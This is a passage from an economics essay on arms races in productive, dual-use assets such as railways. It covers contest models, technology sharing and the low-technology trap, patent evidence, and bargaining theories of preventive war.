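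The reason is how long an extra weapon stays useful. If the rival cannot see it, its benefit fades only through wear and discounting, together 15 per cent a year, so the weapon is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times its first year's benefit. If the rival can see it, the rival's response erodes the benefit by another 20 per cent a year, and the multiple drops to 1/0.35, or about 2.9. A government that knows its purchase will provoke a response buys less. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw therefore recommend that countries let each other monitor their weapon stocks.

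This is consistent with the earlier result, in which a race settled more easily when less of the stock looked threatening. That result applies when a rival sees an asset such as a railway, thinks it harmless and so doesn't arm at all. If the rival cannot see the weapons, it still expects them and arms against what it expects.

However, the railway's owner can think ahead too. If it expects its rival to respond at 10 per cent a year instead of the usual 20, an extra unit is worth 4 times its first year's benefit instead of 2.9, which gives the owner about 40 per cent more reason to build. That raises g from 1 to 1.4 and moves the resting level in the fourth row of the table from 12.5 to 17.5. An innocent appearance still calms the race, but less than the mechanical version of the equations implies.

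van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also work out what two cooperating governments would do, which is to stop buying weapons and let the existing ones wear out until none are left. That makes sense only because weapons in their model produce nothing. Two countries that let their railways rust away would be poorer for it.

### What happens to the economy behind the arms?

An arms race also affects the capital that pays for it. Metz and Viorel combine Richardson's equations with a growth model. In their model, each of two countries has a security level between 0 and 1, and the two levels always add up to 1. In the long run, each country's level equals its share of their combined capital. The less secure a country is, the more of its capital it loses to arms.

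This is why the race hurts the weaker side more. In the example where the stronger country has a 20 per cent lead in technology, the race raises the ratio of its capital per worker to its rival's from about 1.3 to 2.2. The stronger country's security is 0.69, so it loses about 3 per cent of its capital to arms each year, while its rival loses about 7 per cent.

To see what productive arms would do, multiply this drain by 1 − θ, so that a country with a civilian yield of 0.8 loses only a fifth as much capital for the same military effort:

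| Civilian yield, θ | Capital per worker, stronger country | Weaker country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

At a yield of 0.8, the race reduces the weaker country's capital by about a quarter instead of two-thirds. The race does not escalate without limit in any of these cases, because capital has diminishing returns.

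The top row is almost certainly too pessimistic. Metz and Viorel set the maximum drain at 10 per cent because military spending in the Cold War stayed below about 10 per cent of GDP. But their equations subtract that 10 per cent from the capital stock, which in most economies is several times a year's GDP. If capital is worth three years of output, a tenth of GDP is 3.3 per cent of capital, and the same equations give a capital ratio of 1.5 even when arms produce nothing.

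The model also fixes the share of income that each country saves. *A dynamic model of capital and arms accumulation* lets countries choose both investment and military spending. In that model, a sudden threat can reduce investment for a while, and an expected future threat can increase it. In the long run, capital does not depend on the military conflict. A country that saves with the future in mind keeps investing for as long as the return justifies it, so the lasting effect of arms spending is to reduce consumption. *Arms build‐up and arms race in optimal economic growth* reaches an intermediate conclusion, that a defence sector is compatible with growth but a tight race can harm it. How much a race damages a rival's economy therefore depends heavily on how that economy saves.

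### Can a state still exhaust its rival?

If arms burden both economies, but the weaker one more, the stronger side can use the race itself as a weapon. In *Notes on Economic Warfare*, Wolfson (1992, reprinted from 1985) argues that the Soviet Union's economy, and its military power with it, would decline as long as it had to match the United States. He calls gross national product the ultimate weapon. Wolfson and Farrell (1987), in *Economic Warfare between the Superpowers*, add that if the two sides' resources differ, each may be able to weaken the other in this way, by pushing the race towards arms that its rival finds expensive to make.

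Chakraborty's two-country model illustrates how unequal the burden could be. War damage aside, an economy resembling the United States that doubles its military burden from 3.5 to 7 per cent of GDP loses only about 0.1 percentage points of growth, while one resembling Iran that goes from 3 to 10 per cent loses about 1.8 points. Most of this contrast follows from Chakraborty's choice of coefficients, which assume that the first economy gets more innovation from its defence spending and suffers less distortion from it.

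The strategy also requires the rival to match, and the Soviet Union did not always do so. The usual example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Some historians credit it with showing Soviet leaders that they could not afford to keep up. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, tests that account against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry.

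The Soviet response at first looked like matching. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. But many of the projects had begun in the 1970s, design bureaus used the American programme to argue for work they already wanted to do, and the leadership did not commit to deploying anything. The Soviet Union soon turned to advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could counter an American shield, so it didn't have to build its own. Podvig concludes that the American programme complicated arms control and did not help to end the Cold War. The case shows that a state can decline an expensive race if it finds a cheaper reply, though it doesn't show that military spending as a whole was harmless to the Soviet economy. American aims were also mixed. Early in the Reagan administration they included encouraging the Soviet Union to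 restrain its military spending, which is the opposite of trying to exhaust it through that spending.

A rival that matches a build-up of productive assets may benefit from doing so. If a government frightens its neighbour into building railways with a yield of 0.8, the neighbour bears only a fifth of the cost it would bear from building missiles. The neighbour could even end up richer if it had previously neglected its railways. A state trying to exhaust its rival would therefore want the rival to respond with weapons that produce nothing.

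The strategy can still work when only one side's arms pay for themselves. If country A's asset has a ρ of 0.12 in the modified Richardson equations, country B builds pure weapons, and each country sees the other's whole stock as a threat, the race settles with A at about 36 units and B at about 27. It settles because B's fatigue is still at full strength, but B would have stopped at 10 if A's arms had been a burden too. B therefore has to maintain nearly three times as many weapons out of taxes, while A's network supports itself.

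The same asymmetry can outweigh a technological lead. In Metz and Viorel's equations, with their high figure for the drain, suppose the weaker country's arms have a civilian yield of 0.8 and the stronger country's have none. The weaker country ends up with 3.4 units of capital per worker and the stronger with 1.7, despite its 20 per cent advantage in technology. If the yields are swapped, the stronger country has 4.7 and the weaker 1.1. The exact figures are unreliable, for the reasons above, but the direction of the effect is clear. A rich state that competes in pure weapons against a poorer one that competes in railways or shipyards may be weakening its own economy.

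## What happens to the choice between guns and butter when arms also produce?

We can use the guns-versus-butter game, but not Richardson's equations, to work out how much a state would want to arm if its arms also raised civilian output. In the baseline game, each state has one unit of resources, puts half of it into arms and consumes 0.5.

Dual use can change this game in two ways, which have quite different effects. A technology such as computing can make a country better at producing both guns and butter, or the arms themselves can add to civilian output, as a railway does.

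### A technology that improves both sectors

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a technology leader and a technology laggard, each with one unit of labour. The leader can turn its labour into α₁ units of guns, butter or any mixture, and the laggard can make a smaller amount, α₂. If the leader makes G₁ units of guns, it has X₁ = α₁ − G₁ units of butter, and likewise for the laggard.

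Output security, σ, is the probability that each state keeps what it produces and no conflict over it occurs. If there is a conflict, all the butter goes into a common pool, which the two countries divide in proportion to their guns. The leader's expected consumption is therefore

σX₁ + (1 − σ) × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (X₁ + X₂)

Guns have no value in peace, so nobody arms if σ is 1. Otherwise each country adds guns until the last one wins only as much butter as it costs. If both countries have enough resources, each ends up making

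G = (1 − σ)(α₁ + α₂)/4

The two countries arm equally even though one is richer, because each gives up one unit of butter per gun and they are competing for the same pool. With σ = 0 and both technologies at 1, the formula gives the baseline figure of one half. If both technologies doubled to 2, each country would make 1 unit of guns and consume 1, so half of the extra resources would go into arms.

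If the laggard's technology α₂ is below (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) times the leader's α₁, the formula gives more guns than the laggard's whole economy can make. The laggard then makes only guns and lives on what it captures. With σ = 0, this happens when its technology is below a third of the leader's.

The table keeps σ at 0 and the leader's technology at 1:

| Laggard's technology | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Leader's consumption | Laggard's consumption |
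|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The laggard gains whenever it improves, but the leader's consumption first falls and then recovers. Below a third, the laggard puts all of any improvement into guns. It contributes no butter and takes a larger share of the leader's, while the leader makes less butter because it needs more guns.

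Above a third, the laggard puts only a quarter of each improvement into guns and the rest into butter. The leader adds the same number of guns by giving up some of its own butter. The pool therefore grows by half of the improvement, and the leader gets half of that growth.

The recovery is incomplete. Two equally advanced countries together consume 1, the amount the leader could have consumed alone if its neighbour had been too poor to arm. With no output security at all, everything that the second advanced economy adds goes into arms.

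### When would a leader share its technology?

Suppose the leader can share its technology at no cost, and the laggard can use all of it. Sharing moves them to the bottom row of the table, where the leader consumes 0.5. If it refuses, and the laggard's technology is below a third of its own, it consumes

(√(1 + α₂) − √α₂)²

This equals 0.5 when α₂ is 1/8. The leader therefore shares with any laggard above an eighth of its own level and with none below. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", in which a country stays backward because it started out backward and its rival prefers that it remain too poor to arm heavily.

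Whether the leader gains also depends on how much it shares. If the laggard starts at 0.2, sharing everything raises the leader's consumption from 0.42 to 0.50, but sharing just enough to bring the laggard to 0.3 lowers it to 0.35. The leader breaks even only if the laggard reaches about 0.68. It therefore has less reason to share with a laggard that lacks the engineers to use the technology fully. If laggards could reach only 0.6, the leader would refuse to share with any that started below 0.225, and if they could reach only a third, it would never share. The leader might gain by training the laggard's engineers, but even if laggards could use the technology fully, those starting below an eighth would stay in the trap.

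More output security shrinks the trap, lowering the cut-off from 0.125 to about 0.05 when σ is 0.5 and to about 0.009 when σ is 0.9. But security may leave a poor laggard worse off. A laggard with a technology of 0.1 consumes 0.23 when σ is 0, 0.18 when σ is 0.5 and 0.10 when its output is perfectly secure, because it can then consume only what it makes. The paper states that a laggard gains from security whenever it makes some butter, but its own formula gives a gain only if the laggard's technology is above a third of the leader's.

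The cut-off of 1/8 also depends heavily on the contest function. It drops to 1/81 if the exponent is 0.5 instead of 1. In their work on export taxes, Alekseev and Lin put the exponent at about 0.5, which would leave very few countries in the trap.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Camacho and colleagues also consider an economy in which butter needs a second input, such as land, that is in fixed supply. The laggard then always makes some butter, but it puts more of each improvement into guns. If returns diminish strongly enough, the leader loses from any improvement and refuses it whatever the gap. This would happen, for example, if doubling the labour in butter production raised output by only a third.

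The paper is motivated by American restrictions on China's and Russia's access to technology, including the October 2022 limits on semiconductor exports to China. The basic model explains these restrictions poorly. China's general level of technology is almost certainly above an eighth of America's, so the model predicts that the United States would share all its technology. The version with strong diminishing returns fits better, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong they are.

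The leader's reason for sharing is also strange, because it gains from a richer laggard only if it may capture some of the extra butter or get more of it in a settlement. With perfect security, it is indifferent to sharing. Real governments and firms share technology mainly for profit and trade, which the model leaves out, so it probably understates the case for sharing. The model also covers only one period, so it omits the leader's worry that today's transfer will help a rival overtake it later.

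### Do patents follow the pattern?

To test the model, Camacho and colleagues measure technology transfer by the patents that inventors from one country take out in another. Their data cover 1995 to 2018 and contain 62,176 observations of pairs of countries. They treat sanctions between two countries as the sign of potential conflict. They class countries in the top half of the world distribution of patents as leaders and the rest as laggards.

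The regression is a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining flows between pairs of countries. It controls for trade and patent agreements, for anything permanent about each pair, and for anything that affects a source or destination country in a given year, so a rich destination that attracts patents from everywhere doesn't distort the result. The model predicts that when a leader and a laggard are in conflict, fewer patents will flow if the technological gap is wide, and more will flow if the laggard can absorb them.

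The estimates have the predicted signs. Under sanctions, doubling the gap in patent numbers between leader and laggard is associated with about 6 per cent fewer patents flowing to the laggard. Doubling the laggard's own patent count, which measures its capacity to absorb technology, is associated with about 17 per cent more patents flowing to it. Sanctions alone have no detectable effect on the average pair of countries.

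The first of these results is fragile. When the regression includes the gap without the laggard's capacity, doubling the gap reduces the flow by less than 1 per cent, and the estimate is marginally significant. Both measures come from the same patent counts and are closely related, so their effects are hard to separate. If leaders are instead defined as the top quarter of countries and laggards as the bottom quarter, the effect of the gap falls by about half and the effect of capacity is no longer statistically significant. Most of the other checks, including one that uses only trade sanctions, support the main results.

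A bigger problem is that the regression doesn't measure arms, although the theory works through arming. Inventors, not governments, decide where to seek patents, and the data include patents with no military use. Sanctions are also an awkward measure of conflict, because they may themselves be the refusal to share that the theory is meant to explain. Camacho and colleagues tried strategic rivalries and militarised disputes instead, but these gave only 75 and fewer than 30 usable observations, respectively. The results are consistent with the low-technology trap, but also with a simpler explanation, that sanctions disrupt business most in countries with little technology of their own.

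Nor can the test show which side is blocking the transfer. In some cases, theory suggests that it would be the laggard.

### Why might a country refuse a better technology?

*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier version of the model that also covers technologies that improve only one sector. The leader always refuses to share a technology that improves only guns. It is willing to share one that improves only butter, but the laggard may turn down the offer.

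Better civilian technology can leave a laggard worse off, because the laggard then gives up more butter for each gun. It moves workers out of arms, while the leader arms more because there is now more butter to win. Suppose σ is 0.45 and the leader makes one unit of butter per worker. A laggard that makes 0.025 units per worker puts almost everything into guns and consumes about 0.50. If a technology transfer raised its civilian productivity to 0.2, its guns would fall from 0.99 to 0.53, the leader's would rise from 0.05 to 0.16, and the laggard's consumption would drop to 0.44. A large enough transfer would still be worth accepting, since the laggard would consume 0.73 with the leader's technology.

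Gonzalez (2005), in *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness*, reaches a bleaker result for two rivals who start out with the same technology. Each chooses a civilian technology from a range, at no cost, before dividing its wealth between consumption, production and conflict. If A₁ and A₂ are their productivities and m is the exponent in the contest function, rival 1's share of the final output is

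1/(1 + (A₁/A₂)^(m/(1 + m)))

So the more productive rival gets the smaller share. With m = 1, a 21 per cent productivity lead reduces its share from 50 to about 48 per cent.

An example shows why both rivals might choose the worse technology. Each has one unit of wealth and values the two periods equally, and each extra bit of consumption is worth less to it the more it already has. If both use a technology with a productivity of 1.21, each consumes 0.50 in the first period and 0.30 in the second. A rival that alone switches to a productivity of 1 consumes 0.55 and 0.29, which it prefers. Once both have switched, each consumes 0.50 and 0.25, and neither gains by switching back alone. *The use of coercion in society*, a later chapter by Gonzalez on insecure property, gives the general result that both rivals choose the worst technology available when m = 1.

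With a lower m, other outcomes become possible, including unequal ones. The choice of technology can remain inefficient even when the rivals spend almost nothing on conflict. Gonzalez therefore warns against judging the cost of conflict by observable fighting, and describes poverty as "the price of peace".

Basu and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Public Provision of Security in an Insecure Property Rights Environment*, show that a third party can solve the problem. In their model, a government taxes both sides to pay for a guard. The guard cancels a fixed amount of each side's effort at capture, so both can adopt the best technology. Rival states have no government above them to provide such a guard.

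A general-purpose technology raises the receiving country's productivity in guns and butter by the same proportion, so the country can adopt it without becoming a weaker competitor. The laggard therefore always accepts a transfer of dual-use technology, and only the leader has a reason to refuse one.

### Arms that yield civilian output

A country gives up more butter for each unit of arms when its civilian technology improves, but less when the arms themselves produce some butter. What follows is a simple extension of the baseline game, not a published model.

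Give each of two states one unit of resources again, with all output open to capture, and let each unit of arms also produce θ units of butter. A state that puts G into arms makes 1 − G of butter directly and gets θG from its arms, so its total output is 1 − (1 − θ)G. State 1 consumes

G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × [2 − (1 − θ)(G₁ + G₂)]

A unit of arms now costs only 1 − θ units of butter. Each state arms until the gain from a larger share equals that cost, which for identical states means 1/(2G) = 1 − θ, and so

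G = 1/(2(1 − θ))

At θ = 1/2 this reaches 1, the whole of each state's resources, and arming can go no further.

| Civilian yield, θ | Resources in arms | Consumption of each state | Gain from mutual disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
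| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

At yields up to one half, the civilian output from arms makes neither state richer. If the yield rises from 0 to 0.5, each unit of arms means giving up half as much butter as before, so each state builds twice as many. The balance between them stays the same, and each state still gives up half a unit of butter and gets half the pool.

A state would still want the higher yield for itself. If only state 1's arms have a yield of 0.5, it puts 0.83 into arms and consumes 0.59, while its rival puts 0.59 into arms and consumes 0.41. State 1 gains 0.09 entirely at its rival's expense, since total consumption is still 1. The rival can recover the loss by developing arms with the same yield, which returns both to 0.5. Two governments could therefore each have good reasons to replace barracks with railways, even though neither country would end up better off.

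Above a civilian yield of one half, the states have already put all their resources into arms, so any further civilian output reaches consumers. Taken literally, this means every investment in the economy has a military use, which is far-fetched. The result follows from assuming that all output is open to capture. If each state instead keeps its output with probability σ, it puts a share (1 − σ)/(2(1 − θ)) of its resources into arms, up to all of them, where θ is the civilian yield. At σ = 0.8, each state puts a tenth of its resources into arms with no civilian yield and half into arms with a yield of 0.8, but gives up only 0.1 units of butter in both cases. Even fairly trusting neighbours may therefore build very large stocks of militarily useful assets if those assets are productive.

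### What would disarmament be worth?

Disarmament here means putting the same resources into purely civilian assets, which lets each state consume 1. If the arms are ordinary, disarmament doubles consumption from 0.5 to 1. If they have a yield of 0.8, it raises consumption by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, and at a yield of 1 it leaves consumption unchanged. When output security is included, each state gains the smaller of (1 − σ)/2 and 1 − θ.

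When the yield is above 1, the military asset produces more for civilians than the civilian investment it replaced, so disarmament makes both states poorer. This may happen because private investors had neglected railways whose benefits they could not charge for. A state would want to build such an asset even if it had no rival.

Cheating also becomes more attractive. In the baseline, a state that broke an agreement to hold arms at 0.1 would build up to about 0.35 and consume 1.21 instead of 0.9. With a yield of 0.8, the same agreement gives each state 0.98, but a state that broke it would build up to 0.9 and consume 1.62. The punishment is also weaker, because a return to the race leaves each state with 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the baseline.

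Suppose any cheating ends the agreement for good after one round. In the baseline, the agreement holds if each state values the next round's consumption at least 43 per cent as much as this round's. With a yield of 0.8, the minimum rises to 78 per cent. The longer cheating goes undetected, the longer a round lasts and the harder this condition is to meet.

### How much depends on the contest function?

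The consumption level of exactly 0.5 depends on the contest function. With an exponent of m, each state consumes 1/(1 + m) until the yield reaches that level. For m = 0.5, consumption stays at two-thirds until the yield passes two-thirds. The level changes with m, but more arming still absorbs all the civilian output up to that point, because the shares depend only on the ratio of the two sides' arms, which stays the same when both double.

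Hirshleifer also studied contests in which the shares depend on the absolute difference in arms, so a lead of ten ships counts for as much between two large fleets as between two small ones. If such a contest is scaled so that each state again consumes 0.5 when arms have no civilian yield, then raising the yield to 0.2 leads each state to increase its arms from 0.5 to 0.75, and its consumption falls to 0.4. At a yield of a third, both states put everything into arms and consume only a third. A modest civilian yield therefore makes both states poorer than no yield at all, and their consumption doesn't return to 0.5 until the yield reaches one half.

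The gain from disarmament shrinks as the yield θ approaches 1, whatever the contest function. A state with one unit of resources can put at most one unit into arms, and each unit of arms reduces its butter by 1 − θ. If the yield is 0.9, two identical states can therefore each gain at most 0.1 from disarming.

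## Does a race in productive assets make war more likely?

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons they might fight anyway. One side may misrepresent its strength or resolve to get better terms, or the two may find a settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Productive assets mainly affect trust, because a state that outgrows its rival can demand more later.

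### How can a good bargain fail?

Suppose two states dispute an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of it and give the rest to the winner. State B has a 60 per cent chance of winning this year, but State A's new railways and factories will cut that chance to 30 per cent from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 a year to B and 36 to A, so both would do better under any peaceful split that gives B between 54 and 64.

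If B now gets 60 and A gets 40, the split will not last. Next year A could expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 from fighting, so it will no longer accept 40, and B can count on at most 37. If each state values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, fighting at once is worth 1,080 to B in total, while getting the whole 100 this year and 37 a year afterwards is worth only 803. B therefore attacks, though both states would have done better by keeping the 60 to 40 split for ever.

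This is a commitment problem because both states want the bargain, but A cannot bind itself to honour it after growing stronger. The result is a preventive war, which a declining state starts to forestall its rival's growth. B can have this motive even if it does not expect A to attack later, because the declining state, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept".

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that such bargains fail when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. If A's chance of winning rises by Δ and war destroys a share d of the income, patient states fight when

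Δ(1 − d) > d

Here the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.1. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose instead that B's chances fell by three points a year for ten years. A could then let B keep 80 a year for those ten years and 37 a year afterwards. B would do slightly better than by fighting at once, and neither side would gain by fighting in any later year. A would have to live on 20 a year while it grew stronger, which might be hard to justify at home.

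Fearon's own version makes preventive war look far easier to start. B fights if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year's income, and c is B's cost of war in years of disputed income. With δ at 0.95, p₁ at 0.4 and c at a full year's income, a rise of 2.4 points is enough. In Powell's version, with the same patience, it takes about 14 points. In Fearon's, war is a one-off cost and the rising state makes all the offers, so it keeps everything that peace saves. In Powell's, the damage lasts and the declining state makes the offers. A threshold of 2.4 points would imply a preventive war almost whenever one rival outgrew another, so Powell's seems the better guide.

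Scholars disagree about how common preventive wars are. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argued that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war. Fearon's reading of July 1914 is closer to Levy's view. In his account, German leaders feared Russia's growing power, including its railways, and so accepted a serious risk of war, but seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

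A rising state can sometimes make itself safer by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon cites the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals gains of their own.

The disputed object may itself be a source of power, such as a port or a rail junction. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A state can make such concessions without war if it gives ground in steps that each change the balance only a little. In Powell's version, where war does lasting damage, war requires a single concession that shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d), or 11 points in the example.

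### Can the rising state be the one that attacks?

In these models a rising state always prefers to wait, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes a case in which it doesn't. A dominant state that fears a weaker rival's growth restricts the rival's access to raw materials or markets. The rival invests too little because it expects to keep little of what it produces, and it may fight to escape the restrictions.

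The loss from underinvestment can be large. Suppose output rises with the square root of investment, and the weaker state keeps a share equal to its chance of winning a war. If that chance is 30 per cent, the state invests only 9 per cent of the efficient amount, and output net of investment is about half what it could be. War can then make sense even at poor odds, because victory would let the winner invest the efficient amount.

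Their main example is Japan, whose economy grew from 15 per cent of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940 but relied heavily on American oil. In July 1941 Japan moved into Southeast Asia to secure resources, the United States cut off its oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The case fits both the model and the ordinary account of preventive war, since Japan expected to decline under the embargo. Under either explanation, trying to stop a rival's productive growth can cause the war it was meant to avoid.

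### When does the cost of arming cause a war?

A state may also fight because staying armed in peacetime is too expensive. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993), two states repeatedly divide their resources between arms and consumption and decide whether to attack. Arms last for one period, so they are more like soldiers' wages than battleships. Peace requires each state to buy enough arms to deter an attack, but not so many that it would rather fight once and stop paying for them.

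In Powell's later paper, at least one of two patient states prefers war if deterrence costs them more each year than war would destroy. This happens, for example, if their combined arms cost 15 of every 100 units of income and war would destroy 10. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, writing that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

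Productive arms weaken this motive. If the same arms had a civilian yield of 0.8, their net cost would be 3, well below the 10 that war destroys. Productive arms would also weaken the feedback loop in Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, in which a state that arms to deter a rival finds peace less attractive because of the expense, and so becomes harder to deter itself. But both effects depend on how much more the states build. In the guns-versus-butter game, yields of up to one half led both sides to build so much more that they gave up as much butter as before.

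*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) lets arms accumulate, which suits railways and shipyards better than a model without accumulation. In each period, each state decides whether to build one unit and then whether to attack. Units never wear out and cost nothing to keep. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as the defender. Two equal states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. They stop at one unit each if m is 3, three if m is 1.5, and eleven if m is 1.1. The race therefore ends peacefully, but a state that fails to keep up risks being attacked.

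A race can end peacefully only if the states are willing to pay for the arms that keep them safe. In a version of Fearon's model where victory is uncertain, each state has an income of 1 per period and a unit of arms costs 0.5. The winner of a war gains 0.8 of the loser's income, and each state values the next period at 90 per cent of the current one. With the usual contest function, both states build three units and stop. With an exponent of 2, which makes a lead count for more, each would need six units to be safe, and the states fight at the start to avoid paying for them.

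Suppose civilian benefits repay part of each unit's cost. (This extension of the model is not Fearon's.) If they repay 80 per cent, each state builds eight units instead of six, but the states don't fight. Repaying 60 per cent also prevents war, but repaying half does not. A productive race can therefore be longer and safer than a race in pure weapons.

A larger prize, however, makes war more likely. If the winner could take 0.9 of the loser's income instead of 0.8, the states would fight even with 80 per cent of the cost repaid. Productive assets make a country more worth conquering, provided the conqueror can use them. The incentive to conquer also depends on who receives the gains. Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, points out that citizens of one democracy gain little by conquering another at a similar economic level, because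 conquest would not lower their taxes or improve their public services. A ruler who could keep the revenue has more to gain.

War is also a risk when one state wants territory and the other wants only security, since neither can be sure whether the other will build next. In five worked examples in the 2011 paper, the overall chance of war is only 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, but if both sides build once, the chance from then on is 2 to 46 per cent. A race that continues is therefore more dangerous than one that stops early. Unequal building speeds can be worse. With the usual contest function and a prize of 0.8, a state that builds more than 25 per cent faster than its rival attacks at once. An asset that helps its owner build the next one could produce such a difference.

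Fearon's model also gives reason to doubt that the threat of a renewed race can hold an agreement together. The calculation for the repeated guns-versus-butter game depends on the assumption that a cheated state survives to retaliate. If the cheater can conquer that state first, it avoids retaliation.

A stronger state can profit from its arms without fighting by demanding a transfer of resources. Brito and Intriligator's earlier paper, *Conflict, War, and Redistribution* (1985), models this with a single round of arming. When both sides are fully informed, they may redistribute resources but do not fight. War becomes possible when one side is uncertain about the other and is willing to risk fighting to discourage bluffs.

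### Does trade between rivals reduce arming?

Railways and merchant ships also carry trade. The usual argument that trade makes war less likely is that war would interrupt it, but Monteiro and Debs note the long-standing objection that a state afraid of losing trade can be pushed harder by its rival.

Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the Global Economy*, find a separate effect of trade on arming that does not depend on the threat of interruption. In their model, two countries arm to capture a disputed resource, such as oil, that both use in production. If they trade with each other, a country that captures more of the resource leaves its rival with less to make exports from. The country then pays more for those exports, which offsets part of its gain. Each country therefore has less reason to arm than it would without trade.

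Trade lowers total arming in every case considered, but both countries are sure to gain from it only if they have similar mixes of capital and labour. If one has far more capital per worker, trade can lead it to arm more while its rival arms less.

Trade with a friendly third country, by contrast, leads two similar rivals to arm more if they sell it the same goods. Capturing the disputed resource then also reduces the competing supply, which raises the price of the winner's own exports. A railway across the rivals' shared border may therefore ease the rivalry, while parallel railways to ports that serve the same foreign customers may worsen it.

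Data from around the end of the Cold War fit this pattern. Countries with lower costs of trading with their rivals spent less on their militaries, and countries with lower costs of trading with friends spent more. Garfinkel and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Their model leaves out growth. In an earlier model with investment, trade increased the incomes and arms of both countries. That effect could be large for a productive asset.

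### Do arms races precede wars?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that were preceded by an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

Much of that contrast depends on how one counts. Wallace treated each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, so two wars supplied many of the 23. He also measured a race by multiplying the two sides' rates of growth, so a very rapid build-up by one side could count as a race. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, merged the linked disputes and required both sides to be building up. By this count, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races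 and Dispute Escalation*, compared the competing methods and still found a link between build-ups and escalation, and many of the exceptions were in the nuclear era.

Selection is a harder problem than definition. States that expect to fight are likely to arm first, so a race may predict a war without causing it. Studies that start from disputes also miss any race that deterred a dispute. Fearon reports that such studies typically find only 20 to 30 races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War. With 25 races, two more wars would raise the share that ended in war by eight percentage points.

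These studies measure military budgets or forces, so they would mostly miss a race in railways or merchant shipping. They support a modest link between military build-ups and war before nuclear weapons existed, but they can't show whether productive assets strengthen or weaken that link.

### What decides which force is stronger?

Powell's condition gives a rough guide to how fast power has to shift to lead to war. The last column below uses the usual contest function and assumes that the rivals start out equal.

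| Share of disputed income war destroys (%) | Shift in odds needed for war (points) | Rising state's strength after the shift (rival = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 25 | 3 |
| 30 | 43 | 13 |

To make war more likely, the shift has to happen before the two sides can adjust their bargain. A state that outgrows its rival by 2 per cent a year needs about 23 years to gain 57 per cent on it, which leaves plenty of time to renegotiate. Monteiro and Debs call economic shifts large and rapid enough for preventive war "exceedingly rare". The danger is greater if the asset works only once it is complete, as a strategic railway might, or if it speeds up its own expansion, as some people expect of AI.

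An asset's vulnerability can make war less or more likely. If war would wreck the asset whoever won, both states have more to lose and the prize is smaller. If a limited strike could disable the rival's asset with little loss to the attacker, preventive war becomes more attractive. A single dockyard is more exposed to such a strike than a national rail network. The figures in the second column also apply to surprise attack. If striking first instead of second improves a state's odds by more than the figure shown, no peaceful division is safe. However, Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that an advantage for the attacker leads to better outcomes under some conditions, and Fearon notes that states may avoid war when technology makes total defeat more likely.

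A gain in relative strength changes a state's chance of winning most when the rivals are nearly equal. Gaining 57 per cent on a rival raises that chance from 50 to 61 per cent if the two start level, but only from 90 to 93 per cent if the state was already nine times as strong. Preventive war is therefore most likely as a challenger approaches parity. When the gap is wide, there is the risk Monteiro and Debs describe, that the stronger state will use its position to hold the weaker one back.

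A race in productive assets is probably safer than an equally intense missile race if it is slow, both states can build the asset, and both would lose it in a war. It is probably more dangerous if one state suddenly takes the lead in an asset that its rival cannot match but could destroy or seize.

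## What did the railway race before 1914 show?

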